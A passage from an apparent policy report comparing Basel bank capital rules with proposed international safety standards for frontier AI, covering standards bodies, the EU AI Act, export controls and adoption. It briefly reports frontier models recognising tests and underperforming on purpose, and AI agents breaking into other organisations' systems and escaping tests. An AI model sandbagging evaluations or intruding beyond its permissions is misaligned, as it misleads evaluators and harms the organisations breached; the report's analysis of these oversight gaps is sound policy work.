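The EU has applied most of the final reforms since January 2025, but it has twice postponed the rules on market risk, which are now due in January 2027. Zaring reports that both times the European Commission cited uncertainty about what "other major jurisdictions" would do. In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also delayed the whole package for a year, citing uncertainty about when the United States would implement it. It published final rules in early 2026, most of which take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules on banks' own models of market risk take effect a year later.

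Large banks from New York, London and Paris compete for the same trading customers. If France alone raised its capital requirements for trading, French banks would have to charge more than their American rivals or earn less. American bankers complained of the same disadvantage against Japanese banks in the 1980s. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all would prefer to apply the rules together. Banks from different countries compete much less directly for home mortgages, which may help explain why countries are much further along in applying the rules on credit risk.

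### A standard that large members declined to apply

The committee published a standard for banks' holdings of crypto-assets in December 2022. It set a risk weight of up to 1,250% for Bitcoin and other unbacked assets. At a minimum ratio of 8%, a bank holding $100 of Bitcoin could need $100 of capital ($100 × 1,250% × 8%), enough to absorb a complete loss. Tokens backed by conventional assets could qualify for much lower weights if they met strict conditions. Tokens on networks that anyone can use, such as Ethereum, had difficulty meeting them. These included most stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

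Members were due to apply the standard in January 2025, but the committee later gave them another year. The United States and Britain declined to apply it as written. In November 2025 the committee began an expedited review of parts of the standard, and its chairman, Erik Thedéen of Sweden's central bank, said the growth of stablecoins required a different approach.

The critics had a reasonable case, because the market had changed since 2022 and a dollar token backed by short-term government debt is very different from Bitcoin. But the committee had agreed the standard by consensus, and it reopened the text after two of its most influential members refused to use it. A small member's refusal would probably not have had the same effect.

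### Whether the consensus is breaking

In *The Basel consensus is cracking* (2025), Howard Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks the committee is deeply divided despite its call, supported by the American members, to apply Basel III "in full and consistently". Bowman planned to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by 30%, reduce enforcement and exempt many small banks from the Basel framework. Stephen Miran, another Federal Reserve governor, questioned the surcharge on globally important banks. Davies also sees attitudes shifting outside the United States. Britain has told its regulators to consider growth and competitiveness, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy suggested that bank regulation might be holding back development.

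Much of this would not breach Basel III, because the standards are meant for internationally active banks and members are free to exempt small domestic ones. Peer reviewers do not examine staffing or enforcement, so if Davies is right to worry about supervision, American rules could get a better grade while American banks became less safe. Davies wrote three months before the March proposal and thought it impossible to say whether American rules would end up incompatible with Basel. The regulators have since proposed to keep the surcharge but lower it.

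American officials describe the new rules as carrying out the 2017 agreement. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies behind the proposal, said it would "generally implement" the agreement. The agencies argue that some American risk weights had been much higher than those for foreign banks, and that the proposal would narrow the gap. Bowman told Congress that finishing the work would help banks plan their capital and make the requirements better reflect risk.

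Zaring agrees that the proposal fits the framework and urges the Federal Reserve to adopt it. He argues that the Basel process has improved supervision of the foreign banks that American firms are exposed to, and has made competition abroad fairer for American banks. He also expects other countries to move towards whatever the United States adopts. Zaring received no payment for the comment and reports no financial interest. But he argues mainly from the advantages of common rules, and does not consider whether the lower capital level would be enough in a crisis.

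The American proposal therefore looks more like a retreat towards the international minimum than a departure from the system. The EU's exemption for derivatives and the refusal to apply the crypto-asset standard are clearer cases of members setting aside agreed rules. The larger danger may be that members with stricter rules all lower them towards the minimum, which would leave banks with less capital even if the agreement survived. Davies also reports a warning from Klaas Knot, the former chairman of the Financial Stability Board, that if Basel III unravels, countries may stop accepting each other's rules as equivalent. American banks would then lose some access to foreign markets.

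### What delay does to adoption elsewhere

The committee warned in 2020 that delay puts pressure on countries that apply its standards on time. The European and British postponements are direct evidence of this, since both authorities cited the lack of clarity abroad as a reason. But most members went ahead with the credit risk rules without waiting for the United States.

The effect on non-members is harder to establish. The low adoption in Central Banking's 2025 poll may reflect the complexity of the final reforms, or how little some banks trade. India adopted Basel II before the United States had applied it, so outsiders do not always wait for the founders. But a non-member that would adopt the final reforms mainly for access to New York or London has less reason to hurry while those centres have not applied them.

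Host supervisors will not be able to use the committee's grades to judge the new American and European rules for some time. The committee plans to publish its reviews of both sets of rules on risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after it agreed the reforms. A member that has not published its final rules by 1 January 2028 will automatically be graded "non-compliant" until it publishes them.

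## Who could write common safety standards for frontier AI

The Basel Committee could write capital rules because its members already supervised the banks those rules would cover. They also had technical staff, met privately several times a year and could apply the agreed rules in their own countries. No international body has all these advantages for frontier AI, although governments and companies have formed or announced several groups, most of them in 2026.

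| Group | Governments | Companies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes, since 2024 | Australia, Britain, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States | None | China |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned for early 2027 | None | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All other developers |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | All foreign governments and companies |
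| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | United States, China, Google, Meta |

The United States and China, the two main frontier AI states, do not sit together in any of them.

### The network of government institutes

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the mission statement on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), describes the members as "technical organisations". In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain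 coordinates it.

The new name fits the work, which is mostly about how to test models. In one joint exercise, members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists every other member except the United States as a participant.

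The network finished its first guidance on best practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. These instructions don't set a result that a model must reach before its developer may release it.

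The institutes have technical staff and meet regularly, but most of them do not supervise anyone. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets early access to new models under voluntary agreements that the government announced in May 2026, according to the consultancy EY. CAISI cannot demand this access the way a bank supervisor can demand to see a bank's books. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that AI developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The main exception among the institutes is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces a law requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents.

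The US government has power over American developers but has used it without settled rules. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the United States could give it real authority.

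### From the Evian summit to a companies' standards body

The leaders of the G7 met the heads of several AI companies in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. At the meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the governments not to "splinter" into different sets of rules.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends changing this offer so that governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable, because companies can ignore voluntary ones. The commentary cites the Basel Committee as a precedent, although it wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 crisis. Basel rules bind banks only because national regulators apply them. An AI standard could likewise be voluntary for governments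 and still be enforceable against companies, if each government had a regulator with power over its own developers.

Brookings also has a different kind of standard in mind. Its examples mostly concern competition, such as whether smaller firms can get computing power, and have little to do with dangerous models.

Hassabis published a fuller plan on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokers that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency. AI companies would submit their models to a similar body up to thirty days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin,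 2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

Companies would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis argues that it could not otherwise afford the best engineers or enough computing power for large tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 crisis because the firms they rated were paying them. It proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

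Thomas relies more on the make-up of the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as at FINRA, which has 12 independent governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency could order the body to write a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Staff would audit developers, and a developer that disputed a formal decision could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. These protections are sensible, but most would need an act of Congress.

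In July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a frontier AI standards body that would report to the securities regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the idea of federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up the authority without federal oversight. It would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this.

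Such a body would probably have more money and expertise than any government institute. But no law would make other developers join or stop the founders from leaving, and the companies would be writing the rules they have to follow. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, which gives it a reason to object. Still, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are also likely to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry decide international standards.

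### What the two declarations promise

The White House Accord is about how a company should check itself, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

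Banks have similar layers of control, and supervisors rely on them, but no supervisor oversees the AI companies' layers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legal duties, but it commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

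The Paris Call has a more international aim. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down, but that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak.

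The larger weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic signed but their home government, the United States, did not, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion by video. In banking terms, the group lacks the companies' home supervisor. France and the Netherlands can use EU law to act on models offered in Europe, but none of the six governments oversees the places where the two companies train their models.

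### Earlier designs

Before most of these groups existed, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) rated three possible groups of standard-setters on how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much expertise they had.

| Who writes the standards | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Suitable subject |
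|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US-aligned | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through the existing international standards organisations | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

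The ratings are Fort's judgements. The global route's low rating for speed is the easiest to check, because the international standards organisations normally revise a standard only every five years.

The institutes' network now has almost the same members as the Seoul group. It consists of Kenya and all 11 signatories except Germany and Italy. But Fort thought the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff to write standards, and governments have mostly narrowed the institutes' purpose instead. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the American institute was refocused in 2025 on innovation and on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Fort also hoped that preparations for the 2025 AI summit in France might bring American and Chinese institutes together to write standards, but no such group has formed.

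*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an older, more ambitious proposal, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from countries reporting on themselves to inspectors visiting large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Nobody has created such an organisation, and the difficulties Ho and colleagues foresaw remain, especially that rule-making is slow while a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next.

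Thomas's proposed membership rule shows the same problem. It would cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that only a handful of the models on the market in mid-2026 had passed. Thomas expects the supervisor to raise or replace this threshold, because it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do.

### What a common standard could contain today

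The plans and declarations of 2026 overlap enough to suggest a first version of a common standard. It could require every frontier developer to give independent testers access before release, report serious incidents, keep a working way to shut a model down, and have outsiders audit its controls. A regulator could check each of these requirements, for example by confirming that testers had thirty days with the model.

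The text could also set rules for how testers report their results. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluators should state the purpose of a test in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. They have not agreed how standardised the reports should be, which details are too dangerous to publish, or how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around a model.

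Mehta goes further and looks for a counterpart to each of six mechanisms of bank regulation.

| Bank regulation | Proposed AI counterpart | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models | Nothing comparable |
| Extra capital for globally important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | EU category of models with systemic risk |
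| Countercyclical buffer | Stricter controls when AI abilities are rising quickly | Nothing comparable |
| Public disclosure | Mandatory reports on computing power, test results and incidents | Partial EU duties and voluntary company reports |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Some earlier company commitments to pause |
| Central banks' technical staff | Government units with machine learning experts | Institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU |

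Mehta attributes all six mechanisms to Basel III, which is slightly inaccurate because living wills come mainly from the Financial Stability Board and American law. The mapping is mostly useful for separating what governments could copy now from what depends on better measurement. They could require disclosure, shutdown plans and expert staff without any new science, but rules that scale with risk, like those in the first row, require a numerical measure of that risk.

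### Why AI safety has no capital ratio

A capital ratio is imperfect, but its parts are measured in money, and capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. Nobody can similarly add a model's hacking skill to its knowledge of pathogens, or say how much testing would offset the risk from either.

Even a single skill is hard to express as one figure. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a certain cyberattack each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%, while one who allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the limit were 30%, the model would pass the first test and fail the second. Better instructions or tools could also change the result. The network's guidance on comparable settings is meant to reduce such differences, but testers would still have to decide which settings resemble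 real use.

The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top of a test, it no longer shows which is better. Developers also keep changing a system after someone has certified it.

Frontier models can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it than they could, according to 2024 research cited by Mehta. If the test is for dangerous abilities, such a model will look safer than it is. Banks also deceive examiners, for example by renewing bad loans, but an examiner can trace the borrower and the cash. AI testers have no equally reliable record of what a model would have done unobserved.

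Mehta proposes three measures to fill the gap. One, called effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model trained with 100 units of computing power, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 40. If another assessor puts its autonomy at 0.5, it scores 25. Banks used the same kind of discretion to lower their risk-weighted assets. Mehta borrows the Basel remedy, a standard table that limits the values a developer can claim.

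Another problem with the scale is that Mehta defines autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a company releases a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, an existing model's autonomy falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score from 40 to 20, although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this an advantage for tracking the industry as a whole, but it would make the score a poor basis for a fixed minimum.

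Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and their access to the model. A thousand hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's internal workings, but as 200 if they can only send it questions. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. The last measure is a robustness score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, so a model that recognises the tests could get a high score it does not deserve.

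None of these has been tested on real developers, and Mehta concedes that the ratios could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. The Basel Committee also started without a good number, and the institutes' work on comparable tests resembles its early efforts to compare definitions of capital. But a bank with $8 of capital could at least absorb an $8 loss, while nobody yet knows what harm a robustness score of 0.8 would prevent.

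### Whether China should help write the first version

A frontier standard would have to cover only a few companies, and some of them are Chinese. If the standard left those out, American developers could argue that testing and delay put them at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals, as American bankers argued about Japanese banks in the 1980s. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already using arguments about national competitiveness. They also warned that a group of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later. Fort thinks China might reject standards written by the Seoul signatories as illegitimate, and that writing them with China could build trust.

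China would bring some experience to writing common standards. It attended the AI summits in Britain and South Korea, takes part in the international standards organisations, and has drafted tests that a generative model must pass before registration. In 2024 it had no formal safety institute, but Fort names two Chinese organisations that did comparable work.

One reason to begin without China is that allies with similar laws and values should agree sooner on how much risk to accept. Another is secrecy, since a test that shows how a model could attack a power grid is valuable to a rival state. Thomas points out that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances for such work, and thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models used in the United States. Fort adds that many Americans suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations. China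 might also not want to join a group made up mostly of American allies.

The 1987 capital agreement gives some support to starting with a small group, since Britain and the United States wrote the first text alone and Japan soon joined. But the two countries had to change the text for Japan, and they controlled markets that Japanese banks badly needed. A group that wanted China to join later would have to leave room for similar changes, and it could not count on the same pressure.

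Separating the rules from the most sensitive tests would remove much of the disagreement. Thomas objects to Chinese companies voting in an American regulator and seeing secret results. Those objections do not apply to two governments agreeing on when a developer must report an incident or how it should shut down a model, which is close to the subject Fort thought suitable for a group that includes China. China could help write such rules from the start, while allies worked out the tests for cyber and biological weapons among themselves.

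Google has proposed that, in the longer term, each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This resembles the role of the home supervisor in banking. The United States and China would have to trust each other's tests without having seen them, which would be difficult while even allies lack a common measure.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so this may give them an occasion to discuss common safety standards.

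## Whether AI safety standards would spread as capital standards did

If a few governments agreed on a safety standard for frontier AI, other countries would be free to ignore it. Non-member countries adopted the bank capital rules because their banks wanted foreign licences and funding, because their supervisors copied colleagues they met regularly, and because adopting a finished rulebook took less work than writing one. Each of these reasons depended on conditions that may not hold for AI in late 2026. No common AI standard exists yet, so predictions of how governments would respond to one are inferred from the banking record.

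### Withholding models and chips

A bank that wanted a New York branch gave its own government a reason to adopt the Basel rules. Most countries have no frontier AI developer seeking to expand abroad. Their companies buy AI from other countries, so the main way to put pressure on them would be to threaten to cut off their access.

In June 2026, the United States cut off such supplies by imposing export controls on Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the directive of 12 June denied the Mythos and Fable models to anyone who was not an American citizen. Because the test was citizenship, a foreign government could not have regained access by adopting a safety rule.

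A future directive could exempt countries that adopt the standard. But any threat to cut off supplies also gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the June directive was a main reason European companies moved some of their work to Chinese models. In June, President Macron warned the heads of AI companies that such a cut-off would hurt them as well as their European customers.

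Advanced chips are harder to replace because nobody can download them. The US government could require the owner of a foreign data centre to protect its equipment and check its customers' identities before it receives more chips, and could send inspectors to check compliance. Countries that want data centres would then have a strong reason to adopt security rules. Developers would have less reason to change how they test their models, because the conditions would apply to the data centre's owner and not to the companies that rent computing power there. A cloud company could pass the conditions on by refusing customers that do not follow the standard.

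### The EU's rules as a test

The EU can deny AI developers access to its customers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, includes duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

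A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. One of its three chapters covers safety and security and applies only to the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that sign expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

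The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025), though it later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. No Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act and prove their compliance another way.

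The signatures are good evidence that a large market can influence developers based elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it can influence other governments. CSIS compared the code's safety chapter with six bills from American states, the promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts required developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

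CSIS finds that the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on many of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code. CSIS doubts that the EU exported the ideas in these texts through a "Brussels effect", in which the size of the European market spreads EU rules abroad. Most of the state bills take their computing threshold from an order President Biden signed in 2023. This resembles the spread of Basel rules through supervisors' networks more than their spread through licences.

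The texts still differ in which models they cover. The EU's strictest duties normally begin at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ and cover only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that estimate, the EU's strictest duties would cover about eighteen models, and the state laws would cover at most three. Countries that adopted Basel I with their own risk weights created similar differences.

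American regulators assessed both the foreign bank applying to them and its home supervisor, whereas the EU assesses only the AI developer. A developer can therefore meet EU requirements without its own government doing anything. If the EU accepted safety tests by foreign authorities with equivalent rules, other governments would have more reason to create such authorities.

The Commission is now testing how far its powers reach. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI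 Office found the documents insufficient.

Lawyers told Constantin's outlet that the AI Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this doubt. If the lawyers are right, the EU can keep a model off the market but cannot regulate the tests from which these agents escaped. Capital rules do not have this gap, because they cover all the loans on a bank's books.

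In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. A recall would take the model away from European businesses that depend on it, so the Commission may hesitate to order one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months of enforcement will decide whether developers treat the code as a serious commitment or a gesture.

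### Models that anyone can download

A foreign bank needs an office, staff and access to the American payment system to run a New York branch, and the authorities can take all of these away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. If the Commission later orders the developer to withdraw the model, the copies people have already downloaded will still work.

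The AI Act partly covers these models. Huxiu points out that developers of fully open models are exempt from some duties unless the models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Enforcement is harder, because the Commission would probably struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or paying customers in Europe.

Demand for downloadable models is strong. Huxiu reports that one company, Lindy, cut the cost of running its AI by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software. EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure computers, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Running a model locally can keep an agency's data away from the developer, but it does not make the model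 behave safely, so Ofonagoro recommends testing and oversight as well.

Some companies may use these models without knowing it. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators are concerned that open-source software may rely heavily on Chinese AI without its users realising.

Regulators can still set rules for companies that use downloaded models and for the cloud services that host them. Such rules would do little to stop criminals with their own computers, who are among the most dangerous users. But if dangerous abilities appear first in models that developers keep closed, a licensing rule could at least give regulators some time. A contract like the one between Siemens and Alibaba also gives regulators a supplier to question, unlike an anonymous download.

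### Investors, insurers and large customers

A bank's lenders care about the Basel standards because they lose money if the bank fails. An AI company's customers have less reason to pay extra for safety, because they may lose nothing if criminals use the company's model to attack a hospital. A saving like Lindy's also gives them a strong reason to choose by price.

A badly controlled AI model can harm the leading countries, but a country or company that avoids the cost of controlling its models may gain business. In Simmons's theory, this makes AI safety look more like money laundering than bank capital, so a standard would need political pressure to spread.

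Insurers that cover cyberattacks have more at stake, as do investors in developers that could face large lawsuits. Both could insist that a developer follow a safety standard before they provide cover or money. It is unclear how far they already do this. An insurer would need evidence that developers who follow the standard cause fewer losses, and nobody can yet measure this well.

Banks are the large customers most likely to make such demands, because their supervisors can require them to. The European Central Bank told eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October to deal with threats from new AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published practices for financial firms that use AI, though RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* notes that the FSB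 did not write them specifically for frontier models.

The European Central Bank's request concerns how banks protect themselves. A supervisor could go further and allow banks to buy AI only from developers that let outsiders test their models. Developers without bank customers could ignore this rule, but supervisors could probably impose it under their existing powers.

Customers would encourage mock compliance if they asked only whether a developer had signed a standard. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on how well they kept their Seoul promises. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

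### Officials who could copy one another

Basel I spread among bank supervisors who already had legal powers, which most government AI institutes lack. Even the EU, which has strong powers, has few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36.

The EU's member states have also been slow. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for AI supervision. These offices will mostly deal with particular uses of AI, while the AI Office in Brussels will handle general-purpose models. But a country without such an office has nobody whose job is to study another country's AI rules and copy them. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked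 on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, from a company blog post.

Financial regulators have noticed the lack of rules. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He singled out cyberattacks as a danger from frontier models and called on authorities to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of these models (FSB, 2026). Seers, reporting for Reuters, adds that he wanted governments to make this a priority "on a global basis". Bailey said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. He also asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks and to ensure that their most important technology suppliers were resilient.

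PYMNTS interprets the letter as a call to move safety checks from the banks that use AI to the developers that release it. But finance ministries and central banks rarely have power over AI developers, and the FSB promises only to consider what it can do within its own mandate. The ministers and governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, three days after the letter's date. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* reports that they backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation.

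The FSB's network may be more useful than the letter. It includes authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, among them the United States and China, and has contact with about 70 others through six regional groups, according to the FSB. Many of their officials have been adapting foreign rules for decades. They could probably spread a rule on how banks choose AI suppliers much faster than the AI institutes could spread one on how developers train models.

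### Ready-made rules

A country with few AI specialists would save a lot of work by copying an existing text, and the EU has already written one. The AI Act describes the duties of the most advanced developers only in broad terms, and the accompanying code of practice supplies the details. For example, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A ministry could copy these deadlines even if nobody on its staff could test a model.

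Other parts of the code would be harder to use. The code requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but excuses developers that cannot find suitable experts or whose model resembles one already considered safe. A country that copied this rule and insisted on local evaluators might have to excuse every developer. Developing countries usually left out the parts of Basel II that posed a similar problem.

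Such a country might benefit more from other governments' test results than from the text of the rules. If a model had failed a test in Britain or Japan, the country's regulator could refuse it without repeating the test. This would only work if the institutes shared their results.

A country that copies standards also accepts the priorities of those who wrote them. CSIS notes that poorer countries were absent when experts developed the current AI rules. Non-members had no say in Basel I's 8% minimum capital ratio either, but every country that adopted it had banks to regulate, whereas most countries have no frontier AI developers.

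### Whether wide adoption would reduce the danger

Adoption by a hundred countries without frontier developers might matter less than refusal by one country that has them. This objection is mostly right about training models. The best reply is that if only a few countries had strict rules, a developer could train its models elsewhere, and wide adoption would remove that option before anyone used it. Importing countries could also refuse models from a frontier state that rejected the standard, though they could not stop people from downloading them.

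Sceptics can also object that an AI safety standard might fail if a single careless developer ignored it and caused a disaster, whereas a bank that holds more capital is safer even if its rivals do not follow. How much partial adoption helps depends on how evenly the risk is spread across developers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a severe accident in a given year, independently of the others, and the standard halves the risk for any developer that follows it. The second column of the table changes only one developer's chance, raising it to 30%.

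| Who follows the standard | Chance of at least one accident if all ten start at 2% | Chance if nine start at 2% and one at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 41.6% |
| All but one (the riskiest, if risks differ) | 10.5% | 36.1% |
| All ten | 9.6% | 22.4% |

If ten developers are equally risky, getting nine of them to adopt a safety standard brings almost the whole benefit. If one is much more dangerous than the rest, its decision matters more than the other nine decisions combined. The second case may be more realistic, because a developer that takes more risks probably has more to lose from a strict rule and so more reason to refuse it.

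Signing a standard does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU code before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The AI Act did at least let the AI Office demand an explanation.

### Speed, and rivalry with China

Both the Basel Committee's history and the EU's experience suggest that AI rules need not take the 14 years that passed between the committee's founding and its first capital standard. The committee did not set out to write common rules, and once British and American regulators decided to write a standard, they had a text in about three months. In the EU, little more than a year passed between the publication of the code and the start of enforcement. AI models change within months, but the AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a model below the computing threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough, so it does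 not need a new law each time developers find a way to train with less computing.

Basel I took about a decade to reach a hundred countries, and an AI standard that spread at that pace might be out of date by the time it got that far. A country could keep up by requiring developers to follow the latest version of a foreign standard, so that each update applied automatically. But its parliament might refuse to let foreigners rewrite part of its law.

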